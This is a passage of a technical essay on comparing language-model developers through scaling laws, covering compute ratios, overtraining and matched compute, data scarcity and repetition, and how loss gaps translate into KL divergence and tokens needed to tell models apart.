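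The two teams also used different text and different tokenizers. Kaplan's team trained on web pages linked on Reddit, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while Hoffmann's trained on a mixture of web pages, books, news and code. Kaplan and colleagues note that the scale constant in their formula depends on the tokenizer and has no fundamental meaning. A gap in nats per token grows in proportion to the length of the tokens, but changing from Llama 2's tokenizer to Llama 3's would raise it by only about a quarter, which is too little to explain a factor of 3.5.

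Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to level off eventually, although they saw no sign of it in their data. They noticed that at large scales it predicts a lower loss than their separate trend for data allows, and they expected the formula to break down at or before the point where the two trends cross. They put that point at about 10,000 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats, but considered it uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 116,000 petaflop-days, beyond even the upper end of that range, so the formula should not be used there. An analyst who does use it will overstate a lead several times over.

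### The same ratio is worth less as both models grow

With a threefold compute lead, the leading model's reducible loss is 16% lower than the trailing model's under Hoffmann's constants and 18% lower under the refit. With a tenfold lead, it is 30% or 34% lower. These percentages don't depend on the size of the trailing model, but the gap in nats shrinks as both models grow, as it does on the invented curve.

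| Trailing model's compute | Tenfold gap, Hoffmann's constants | Tenfold gap, refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Each time both models' compute grows a hundredfold, the gap in loss falls by half or slightly more. Keeping the gap constant would require an ever larger ratio, and eventually no ratio would be large enough, because even infinite compute can only remove the reducible loss that the trailing model has left. If the trailing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, that limits the lead to 0.155 nats with Hoffmann's constants and 0.095 nats with the refit.

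Gundlach and colleagues work out what happens when the ratio does keep growing. In their model, a follower spends $1,000 on every training run, while the leader starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Better hardware and methods also multiply both sides' effective compute by about 3.9 a year. The gap widens at first because the two start level. It then reaches a peak, at the time

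t = ln(ln(g × s) / ln g) / (γ × ln s)

where g is the yearly improvement that both sides share and s is the yearly growth in the leader's spending. With Hoffmann's exponent, the peak comes after about 3.3 years, when the leader has roughly 70 times the follower's effective compute and the gap is 0.20 nats. After ten years the leader has about 340,000 times as much, but the gap is down to 0.09. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. Using Kaplan's 0.057 instead, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

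This model assumes that better methods help both sides equally and that both are predicting the same kind of text. If the largest runs gain more from better methods, as the evidence on scale-dependent efficiency suggests they might, the gap would close more slowly.

### Whether one power law is the right shape

The result that a tenfold lead always removes the same share depends on Hoffmann's formula having the right shape. The formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so extra tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested this with about 1,000 models. They found that the drop in loss from increasing the training tokens by a factor of √2 depended on the size of the model as well as the number of tokens.

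Their own formula lets the data exponent vary with model size. On larger runs they had left out of the fit, including a model with 25 billion parameters, it was off by 0.50% on average, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's form. An error of 2.68% in a loss of 1.9 nats is about 0.05 nats, more than the gap for a tenfold lead. Subtracting one model's predicted loss from another's would cancel some of that error, but only to the extent that both predictions are wrong in the same direction. And if the data exponent varies with size, γ is no longer constant, so the share that a tenfold lead removes would depend on the starting point.

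Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a related problem when they fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different slopes. They left this curvature out of their analysis. The curvature matters more here than it did for Chinchilla, because 10²⁵ FLOP is over 3,000 times the largest of the fixed budgets (3 × 10²¹ FLOP) at which they compared model sizes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the formula predicted poorly when the largest run to be predicted had only 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. It also notes that the formula is intended for choosing the ratio of parameters to tokens, which is easier than forecasting the loss.

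How well the small models are tuned also affects the curve. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no usable law appeared. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so careless tuning worsens their results more and changes the curve's slope. Two teams could therefore measure different exponents because one tuned its small models more carefully.

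### The gap also depends on the text

All the gaps so far are averages over a broad mixture of text. The same two models can be further apart on one kind of text than on another, and Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how such differences change with compute. They trained 255 models on three collections of text, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They then divided the loss on one kind of test text by the loss on a baseline text, and fitted the ratio as a power of compute:

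loss on the text / loss on the baseline ∝ C^(baseline's exponent − text's exponent)

If the text has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster and the ratio shrinks.

Their clearest example is the loss on answers to MMLU questions. For models trained on the Nemotron-CC dataset, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56, a drop of 0.89. On humanities questions, the same increase lowered it from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61, a drop of 1.55, which is about 1.7 times as large.

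Kaplan's finding that a change of text shifts every model's loss by roughly the same amount does not hold here, since the difference between the two subjects shrank from 0.71 to 0.05. But Held's fits include no loss floor, and the budgets are at least 100,000 times smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP. Loss on the science questions may have been closer to its floor, in which case the fitted exponents would not hold for much larger models.

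The results for regional varieties of English were more mixed. As compute grew, the percentage gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster. The gaps shifted when Held and colleagues made the models larger, but not when they trained a model of fixed size on more tokens, so the outcome also depends on how a leader uses its extra compute.

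The percentage gap can widen even if the leader gains just as much on those texts in absolute terms. If the loss on Nigerian English were always 0.05 above the loss on American English, the gap would grow from 4.2% to 5.9% as the American figure fell from 1.20 to 0.85. If that fall took a hundredfold increase in compute, the gap would grow by 0.85 percentage points for each tenfold increase, which is near the top of the range that Held and colleagues measured. The constant shift that Kaplan and colleagues described could therefore account for most of the widening, in which case a leader's advantage in nats would be about the same on every variety.

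## When the two models do not lie on one curve

The gaps calculated so far assume that both developers split their compute between parameters and tokens in the way that minimizes loss. Compute alone determines the loss only under that assumption. The Chinchilla formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives a loss for every combination of parameters (N) and tokens (D), and many combinations use the same compute but have different losses. The curve of loss against compute shows the lowest loss for each amount of compute, so a model with any other split lies above the curve.

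Developers often overtrain a smaller model, which means training it on more tokens than is best for the compute spent, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) gives 290 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

### Converting each loss to matched compute

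To compare such models, an analyst can convert each one's loss into the compute of the optimal run that would reach the same loss. Call this the matched compute. The conversion has three steps:

1. Put the model's N and D into the formula and add the parameter term to the data term. The sum is the reducible loss, R.
2. Split R as an optimal run would. In an optimal run, α times the parameter term equals β times the data term, so the parameter term is βR/(α+β) and the data term is αR/(α+β).
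3. Solve for the size and token count of that run, N\* and D\*, and multiply to get its compute, 6N\*D\*:

N\* = (A(α+β) / (βR))^(1/α)

D\* = (B(α+β) / (αR))^(1/β)

For two models, there is a shortcut. The ratio of their matched computes is

(trailing model's R / leading model's R)^(1/γ)

where γ is the compute exponent. The floor, E, drops out, which helps because it is hard to measure. In the refit of Chinchilla's formula by Besiroglu and colleagues, the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about as large as the gap for a tenfold lead at 10²⁵ FLOP.

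The conversion needs all the constants except E, and not every scaling study provides them. A popular shortcut is to fix the compute, train models of several sizes and fit a parabola to their losses. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* explains that this method recovers the two exponents but not the full loss surface. A developer can use it to choose a model size, but not to estimate how much a different size would raise the loss.

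### Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the refitted constants, the parameter term is 0.173 nats and the data term 0.032, so R is 0.205 and the predicted loss is 2.02.

An optimal run with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. Meta therefore used 5.5 times as much compute as the optimal run would need. An analyst who knew only the loss and read the compute off the optimal curve would underestimate Meta's compute by that factor.

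Parameters account for 85% of this model's reducible loss, so more tokens could not have helped much. The formula predicts that even with unlimited data, an 8-billion-parameter model would only match the loss of an optimal run of about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The factor of 5.5 is uncertain. Hoffmann's original constants, unrounded, give 2.5, because they put the best ratio at this scale near 56 tokens per parameter rather than 19, so a model with 1,900 is closer to balanced. The refit fits better, but its estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The runs behind it are also much shorter than Llama's. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that the runs Besiroglu's team recovered go up to 318 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what Llama 3 8B was trained on.

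### What overtraining does to a compute ratio

Overtraining can make a lead look smaller or larger than it is. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about the same number of tokens as the 8-billion one, so their compute ratio is 8.75. The single curve gives a gap of 0.048 nats for that ratio, starting from an optimal run of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The surface gives 0.092 nats, nearly twice as much, because the larger model is much less overtrained. Its matched compute is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that Meta used. The ratio of the two models' matched computes is 28, rather than 8.75.

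A hypothetical model with a third of the compute of Llama 3 8B would have a lower predicted loss if it split that compute optimally between parameters and training tokens. With 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, its predicted loss is 2.00, which is 0.02 nats below Llama's.

### What the developer got for the extra compute

If Meta had wanted the lowest loss for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, it would have trained a model with about 81 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, according to the refit. That model's loss would have been 0.054 nats lower, but running it would have taken ten times as much compute, since a model uses about two operations per parameter for each token.

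The 34-billion-parameter model with the same loss as Llama 3 8B offers a fairer comparison. Training it would have taken 5.9 × 10²³ fewer FLOP, but it would have used about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ more FLOP for each token it processed. The two totals are equal after about 11 trillion tokens, and beyond that the overtrained Llama 3 8B uses less compute overall. Gadre and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle, which found more generally that if a developer expects enough use, training a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's rule recommends minimizes total compute.

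Reasoning at length and sampling many answers use more compute per query, which strengthens the case for overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) optimizes model size, training tokens and the number of sampled answers together under one budget for training and use, and concludes that overtraining is then optimal. So a high loss for the training compute used doesn't show that a developer is inefficient. The developer may have accepted it in exchange for lower running costs, which the loss gap doesn't measure. Pretraining loss also wouldn't reflect any damage from overtraining that appears only after fine-tuning.

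### A law for overtrained models

Researchers usually fit the Chinchilla formula to runs near the best split, and such runs contain little information about overtraining. If every run had 20 tokens per parameter and α and β were equal, both terms would shrink by the same factor as the models grew, and the fit could estimate only their sum. Many combinations of A and B would then match the data equally well but predict different losses for a model with 1,900 tokens per parameter.

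Gadre and colleagues set out to test the overtrained region directly. They write M for the number of tokens per parameter and assume that α and β are equal. Substituting N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6) into the formula gives

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^γ + b × M^(−γ)) × C^(−γ)

where γ is half of α, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. The bracket contains no C. Models with the same M therefore follow a power law with the usual compute exponent, and overtraining only raises the curve. In a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each value of M gives a parallel line.

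Two equally overtrained models can therefore still be compared by their compute ratio. The leader's reducible loss is lower by the usual percentage, but the gap in nats is larger because overtraining leaves both models with more reducible loss.

The formula also shows how inefficient overtraining is. If M is m times the best ratio, the reducible loss rises by a factor of (m^γ + m^(−γ))/2, and the compute used is the matched compute times that factor raised to the power 1/γ. The table uses the refit's compute exponent, 0.178, and a best ratio of 20.

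| Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the best ratio | Increase in reducible loss | Compute spent ÷ matched compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2 | 0.8% | 1.04 |
| 200 | 10 | 8.5% | 1.6 |
| 640 | 32 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 36% | 5.5 |

Small departures from the best ratio of tokens to parameters raise the loss only slightly. In Gadre's experiments, models with 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter all fell roughly on the compute-optimal frontier.

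To test the law, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to only five small runs for each dataset. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, an 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter, supplied the information about overtraining. The five runs took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

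A fit to these runs predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 tokens per parameter) to within 0.7%, although training that model took over 300 times the compute used for the fit. The prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter was also within 0.7%.

This is strong evidence for the form of the law, since the fit extrapolated in size and in overtraining at once. But an error of 0.7% is large compared with the differences between models. For Llama 3 8B it would be 0.014 nats, enough to put the matched compute anywhere between 0.9 × 10²³ and 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's training compute would then be 3.7 to 8 times the matched compute.

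The experiments also stop at a third of Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters. Gadre and colleagues call that model an outlier and say it is unclear whether its 15 trillion tokens included repeats. At the low end, runs with only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the test text. Models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, scaled predictably when tested on German, but the law often predicted their loss on computer code badly.

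### Farseer as a rival surface

The law keeps the Chinchilla formula's assumption that extra tokens help small and large models equally. Farseer, the formula that Li and colleagues fitted to their thousand or so models, drops it. Its general form is

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) × D^(−A(N))

U(N) is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. The data coefficient B and the data exponent A are constants in Chinchilla's formula, but here they depend on N. As printed, the fitted exponent falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion.

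The two surfaces disagree most about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues find that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 holds only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP and that the best ratio keeps rising with compute. If so, models with hundreds of tokens per parameter are less overtrained than Chinchilla's surface implies, and their matched compute is closer to the compute their developers used. Li and colleagues cite the high ratios of recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as support, but this is weak evidence because developers who care about running costs would choose high ratios under either surface.

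Farseer's accuracy on held-out runs is better evidence, although the test extrapolated less far in compute than Gadre's did. Bryant and Liu calculate that the seven held-out runs had only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. They also refitted the Farseer and Chinchilla formulas to other teams' data and predicted the runs with the most compute. Farseer's typical error was smaller than Chinchilla's on Hoffmann's runs (1.5% against 2.3%) and the same on Gadre's (3.7%), though only four of Gadre's runs were held out. Farseer probably describes the data it came from better than Chinchilla does, but its advantage elsewhere is modest.

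Farseer is also hard to use in practice for comparing developers. Li and colleagues measure loss in bits per character on their own test text, so their constants can't be mixed with losses in nats per token. The printed constants also fail to reproduce the rising ratio. Minimising the printed formula gives about ten tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOP and fewer than five at 2 × 10²³. Rounding may be the cause, because several of the constants sit inside nested exponentials, where small changes have large effects. The fitted loss also approaches almost zero as N and D both grow without limit, which can't be right for text that is partly unpredictable. Anyone using Farseer should refit it to the released data and stay near the range of the runs.

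### When the tokens run out

Both surfaces assume that a developer with more compute can also get more text. If both developers have already used all the good text available, the leader can spend its extra compute only on parameters. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term then stays fixed, and the lowest loss any model can reach is E + B/D^β. The data term acts as a second floor on top of the first. The gap for a compute ratio of k becomes

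ΔL = (trailing model's parameter term) × (1 − k^(−α))

The exponent is now α, which is about twice γ, so each increase removes a larger share. That share comes only from the parameter term, which is about half of the reducible loss in an optimal run.

The table starts from the refit's optimal run at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the parameter term is 0.048 nats and the data term is 0.046 nats.

| Increase in compute | Gain, parameters and tokens both grow | Gain, parameters alone |
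| --- | --- | --- |
| First tenfold | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Second tenfold | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| All further increases together | 0.042 | 0.010 |

The first tenfold increase in compute still brings five-sixths of its normal gain, so a shortage of text reduces a lead of that size only slightly. The second tenfold increase brings less than three-fifths. After that, the developer with fixed data can gain only another 0.010 nats, however much compute it adds. For pairs of models short of text, the compute ratio therefore overstates the lead, and the overstatement grows with the ratio. A developer with exclusive text, or text it produces itself, could gain more than the ratio would predict.

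### Training on the same text again

A developer short of text can also train on the same text more than once, with each complete pass called an epoch. Chinchilla's formula can't represent this repetition, because its D stands for both the tokens a model has processed and the distinct tokens available. For four epochs on 5 trillion tokens, D could be set to 20 trillion, which treats repeated text as if it were new, or to 5 trillion, which treats the repeats as worthless.

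*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, replaces D with an effective number of tokens, D′. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and the total levels off:

D′ = D × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

D is now the number of unique tokens, r is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. If R\* is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, forty are worth about 15, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. For oversized models, the formula uses an effective parameter count that levels off in the same way.

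With these numbers, a few repeats are almost as good as new text, so repetition lowers the second floor but doesn't remove it. In the example above, even unlimited repetition would only cut the data term from 0.046 to 0.017 nats.

In this formula, extra epochs and extra parameters may stop helping but never do harm. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues later found evidence against this in a paper summarised in ArXivIQ's *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They studied training with a fixed stock of text and no limit on compute, and found that the standard remedies, more epochs and larger models, both led to overfitting. The models kept getting better at predicting the training text but eventually got worse on new text. With much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, performance again improved steadily as models grew.

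Kim and colleagues propose judging a training method by the loss it approaches as compute grows indefinitely. By this standard, if both sides have ample compute and the same text, the side whose method approaches the lower loss is ahead, and the compute ratio is of little use for measuring its lead. However, the experiments used a corpus of only 200 million tokens, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of its size at the frontier.

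*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repeated tokens to Chinchilla's formula. It finds that past a certain point, further repetition is counterproductive and the compute is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay reduces the penalty coefficient by about 70%. The harm from repetition therefore depends partly on the training recipe, so two developers with the same unique text and compute could still reach different losses.

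Bryant and Liu identify three structural faults in Chinchilla's formula. First, it doesn't distinguish between total and unique tokens. Second, it puts no upper limit on the loss. With 1,000 training tokens, the refit predicts a data term of over 160 nats, yet a model that guessed uniformly among the 32,000 tokens of Chinchilla's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4 nats. This fault hardly affects comparisons between large models. The third fault, which does affect them, is that the formula can't represent overfitting, because for a fixed amount of data it always predicts that a larger model is better.

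Their replacement keeps unique tokens, D, separate from the total processed, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ′/D^δ

L₀ is the loss from uniform guessing, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The first two terms of h resemble Chinchilla's. The third represents overfitting and grows when a model has many parameters relative to its unique data. Its exponent, γ′, is unrelated to the compute exponent. When data is plentiful and none is repeated, the formula reduces to approximately Chinchilla's.

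Because the first term falls with N and the third rises, each amount of unique data has a best model size. Models larger than this have a higher loss, even with unlimited compute. With the constants Bryant and Liu fitted to Muennighoff's runs, the best size for 10 billion unique tokens is about 3.7 billion parameters. Under this formula, a developer that used a large compute lead only to add parameters could end up with a higher loss.

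The evidence for the new formula is good but uneven. Using Muennighoff's runs, most of which repeat data, Bryant and Liu predicted the 10% of runs with the most compute from the other 90%. The typical error was 9.3% with Chinchilla's formula, 8.3% with Muennighoff's and 6.0% with theirs. Across nine datasets and two kinds of test, their formula did best in 16 of 18 cases. In one of the two exceptions, which is relevant here, they trained small language models on repeated children's stories and predicted the runs with the most compute. Their formula's error was 18%, compared with 8% for Muennighoff's.

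Even the smaller of these errors, 6%, is too large for comparing frontier models. At a loss of 2 nats, it is 0.12 nats, almost four times the gap the refit predicts for a tenfold compute lead at 10²⁵ FLOP. Muennighoff's runs include extreme cases of up to 9,000 epochs, and errors should be smaller for a handful of epochs. But no formula yet predicts small loss gaps reliably when one model has trained heavily on repeated text.

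### What to know about each model before using a single curve

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the parameters nor the tokens. If all that is known is a threefold compute ratio, and either model might have anything from the best number of tokens per parameter to a hundred times as many, the ratio of matched computes could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 17. The following details narrow that range:

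1. How many parameters and training tokens does each model have? A single curve is adequate if both models have similar numbers of tokens per parameter, or if both are within about a factor of four of the best ratio, where the penalty is at most about 20% of the compute. Otherwise, convert each loss to matched compute.

2. How many of the tokens were unique? Up to a few epochs, counting repeats as new text probably does little harm. With more, or if one developer had much more text than the other, the formula needs separate figures for unique and total tokens.

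3. Does the parameter count include the vocabulary? Llama 3's tokenizer has 128,256 tokens, and the layer dimensions that Marin lists for the 8-billion-parameter model imply that about a billion of its parameters only convert tokens to and from the model's internal format. Li and colleagues leave out the parameters that represent input tokens, while other teams count everything. Dropping all one billion would raise the refit's predicted loss by 0.008 nats, about half the gap for a threefold lead at 10²⁵ FLOP.

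4. Is either model a mixture of experts? In these sparse models, training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones that process any one token, rather than on the total. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Its compute of 10²³ FLOP implies about a trillion tokens, and using the total count in 6ND would overstate the compute eightfold. For predicting loss, neither count is right. With 16 billion parameters, the refitted dense formula gives a parameter term of 0.136 nats, and with 129 billion it gives 0.066. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between, since the inactive parameters help but not as much as active ones would. The safe course is to use a curve fitted to sparse models of similar design, as Marin's team did when it forecast this run's loss before launch.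 The final loss came in below the forecast of 2.252.

5. Did both models use a recipe like the one behind the surface? Bryant and Liu stress that fitted constants hold only for one architecture, one mixture of training text and one training procedure. If the two developers differ in these, the surface can correct for the split between parameters and tokens, but the difference in methods has to enter separately, as effective compute.

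## What a loss gap means: how easily text tells two models apart

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model trained with ten times the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model has a loss that is lower by 0.032 nats per token. One way to interpret such a small gap is by how much text an observer would have to read to tell which model is better.

### From loss to KL divergence

Let p(x) be the probability that x comes next in real text, and q(x) the probability that a model gives it. Adding and subtracting ln p(x) splits the model's loss, also known as cross-entropy, into two sums:

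L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model. The second is the KL divergence from the text to the model, written KL(p‖q), which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the text's exactly. For a leading model A and a trailing model B, the entropy cancels:

L(B) − L(A) = KL(p‖B) − KL(p‖A)

A loss gap therefore measures how much further B is from the text than A is, rather than how far A and B are from each other. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and A gives "yes" a probability of 60% while B gives it 40%. Both models have a loss of 0.714 nats, so the gap is zero, but the KL divergence between them is 0.081 nats.

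Real models also differ by much more than the gap between their losses. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random starting point. The KL divergence between copies was about 0.1 bits per byte, or 0.28 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. Kaplan and colleagues put the difference in loss between such copies at about 0.02 nats.

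### The floor is not a measured entropy

The floor, E, is only an estimate of the entropy, because it comes from extending a fitted curve to infinite compute. Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls it a "dangling parameter", since researchers can only estimate it along with the formula's four other constants. E could also include loss from patterns no transformer can learn, such as those that depend on text too far back for the model to see.

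Comparing E with other estimates of entropy doesn't settle the matter. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) converts Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character, assuming 4.5 characters per token. Most other estimates, from text compression and from games in which people guess the next letter, are around 0.8. But Hoffmann's formula gives the Chinchilla model itself a loss of 1.94 nats, which is 0.62 bits per character by the same conversion, and no model's average loss can be lower than the entropy. So 0.8 can't be the entropy of the same text unless the conversion is wrong. Liu suspects the tokenizer explains the difference. Most of the other estimates are also only upper limits, so the entropy could be below 0.8.

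This affects any comparison between a model and human writers, because that comparison depends on the model's reducible loss. It doesn't affect the difference between two measured losses.

### Telling a model from a human

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) interpret the reducible loss through a kind of Turing test, a method known as the direct approach. A judge who starts with even odds reads text one token at a time, knowing that either a human or a model wrote all of it. For each token, the judge divides the probability that a human would have written it by the probability that the model would have, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The judge stops when the total shows that one author is, say, ten times as likely as the other.

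If the text is human, the total rises by an average of KL(p‖q) per token, which is the model's reducible loss. It moves up and down at random around that trend. Wald's identity, a result from the statistics of sequential tests, says that the average total at the end equals the average number of tokens read times the average rise per token. Ignoring the small chance of a wrong verdict, this gives

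tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / reducible loss

An ideal judge knows every probability exactly and wastes no evidence. For an optimal 10²⁵ FLOP model, with a reducible loss of 0.095 nats on the refitted curve, such a judge would need about 24 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns from the same evidence more slowly by a constant factor, which they call the slowdown. With a slowdown of 50, a human judge would need about 1,200 tokens.

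They link the test to human work by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts could not tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, even after reading a whole paper, the model would have to be at least as good at producing papers as the scientist. The compute needed to pass the test is only an upper bound on the compute needed to do the work, because a model can be competent without resembling a human. For example, a Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make.

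Barnett and Besiroglu used this bound to forecast how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, which would have dramatic effects on science and the economy. They described the result as highly speculative. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* extends the work to forecast when such AI might arrive, with a warning that the outputs are not its authors' all-things-considered views.

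The forecast is very sensitive to the scaling law. Liu assumes a slowdown of 10 and uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. On Hoffmann's curve, GPT-4 could pass as human for about 170 tokens. Passing for the length of a 4,000-word paper would take two billion times as much compute, which Liu estimates would cost 200 years of global GDP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives a compute multiple of about ten million instead of two billion.

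A compute lead keeps its value as models grow if it is measured by how many tokens a model can write before an ideal judge can tell it from a human. On the refitted curve, ten times the compute always multiplies that length by about 1.5. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the trailing model lasts 24 tokens and the leader 37. At 10²⁷ FLOP, they last 55 and 83, so the difference has more than doubled, although the loss gap has fallen from 0.032 nats to 0.014. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially, the two sides eventually converge on any measure that has an upper limit, but the leader may stay ahead forever on a measure without one. A shrinking loss gap is therefore weak evidence that a lead no longer matters.

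### Objections to the direct approach

Nobody can build the ideal judge because, as Liu points out, it would need the exact probability of a human writing any given phrase, including phrases that appear in no collection of text. Liu suggests testing people on the outputs of two language models instead, since a researcher can calculate the probabilities for both.

This makes the slowdown hard to measure. Barnett and Besiroglu got their range of about 10 to 290 by polling colleagues. Liu's estimate of 5 to 14 is based on an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. But the game used several models, and Liu had to use GPT-4's estimated compute to calculate how well an ideal judge would have done.

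Sempere doubts that the slowdown is constant. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and people also misread evidence as well as updating on it slowly. A model might also be nearly indistinguishable from a human most of the time but occasionally give itself away, like an image generator that draws a hand badly. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly except that it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense that no human would write. This raises its loss by only 0.01 nats. With a slowdown of 50, the formula predicts that a human judge would need about 11,500 tokens to identify the model. But the model would write some nonsense after about 100 tokens, and the judge would notice at once.

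The formula fails here partly because loss measures how well a model predicts human text, whereas the judge reads text the model wrote. The relevant quantity is therefore KL(q‖p) rather than KL(p‖q). Liu treats the two as equal when the model is close to human, but in this example KL(q‖p) is infinite.

The method also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, and that one long enough sample is typical of all the others. Sempere finds this reasonable as an approximation but wonders whether it holds for texts that report new discoveries. Barnett and Besiroglu think the largest uncertainty is how long a model must pass as human before it could replace human work, which they put at about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the method empirically. These objections are serious for a forecast of when AI will transform the economy, but they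 don't undermine the basic link between loss and evidence per token.

### Telling two models apart

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues adapt the test to two models. The observer now reads human text and adds up the logarithm of model A's probability for each token divided by model B's. If A is the better model, the total rises by an average of ΔL per token, where ΔL is the loss gap. The observer stops when one model is ahead by a chosen factor. If a is the accepted chance of picking the worse model, the factor is (1 − a)/a, and

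expected tokens = (1 − 2a) × ln((1 − a)/a) / ΔL

At 5% error the factor is 19, and the numerator is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. Detecting gaps of 0.017, 0.032 and 0.046 nats then takes about 156, 83 and 58 tokens, respectively. By this estimate, even a threefold compute lead at 10²⁵ FLOP would be detectable within a paragraph or two. Gundlach and colleagues add that specialised text would require fewer tokens than a random sample.

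These counts are probably too low for most pairs of models, because the 5% error rate assumes that one of the two models wrote the text, when in fact humans did. If model A had written it, B's probability for the text divided by A's would average 1 over all the texts A could write. The ratio could then reach 19 in at most about one text in 19, which is where the 5% comes from. For human text, the average need not be 1. Barnett and Besiroglu's test avoids this problem because its text does come from one of the two candidates. Gundlach and colleagues adopt Barnett and Besiroglu's assumptions and leave it to future research to determine when they hold.

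The missing quantity is how much the models' relative performance varies from token to token. If V is the variance of the difference in log-probability per token, treating the total as a continuous random walk gives the number of tokens needed for a true 5% error rate:

expected tokens ≈ (2.65 / ΔL) × (V / (2ΔL))

This matches Gundlach's formula only if V is twice the loss gap. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that V/2 approximates the KL divergence between the two models, provided both are close to the source of the text. If A were the source, that divergence would equal the loss gap, and the formula would be right. Otherwise, the count is higher than the formula gives, by a factor equal to the divergence divided by the loss gap.

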